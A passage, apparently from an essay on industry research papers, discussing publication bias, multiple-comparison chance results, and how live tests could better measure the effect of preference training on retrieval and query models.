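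Companies also choose which projects to publish, and a successful launch makes a better paper than an abandoned one. If 40 changes had no effect, we would still expect about one to show a significant gain by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A reader who sees only that one report can't correct for the other 39. Most of the failures reported in these papers are problems that the team went on to solve. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite an academic study in which reinforcement learning for document expansion made the queries less varied and hurt retrieval.

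A live test between an SFT model and the same model after preference training would measure the effect of preference training more directly, and a company could publish the result without releasing any private data. Apple's raters had already seen both versions in the production setup, but the live test that Yuan and colleagues report compared only the final model with the old system.
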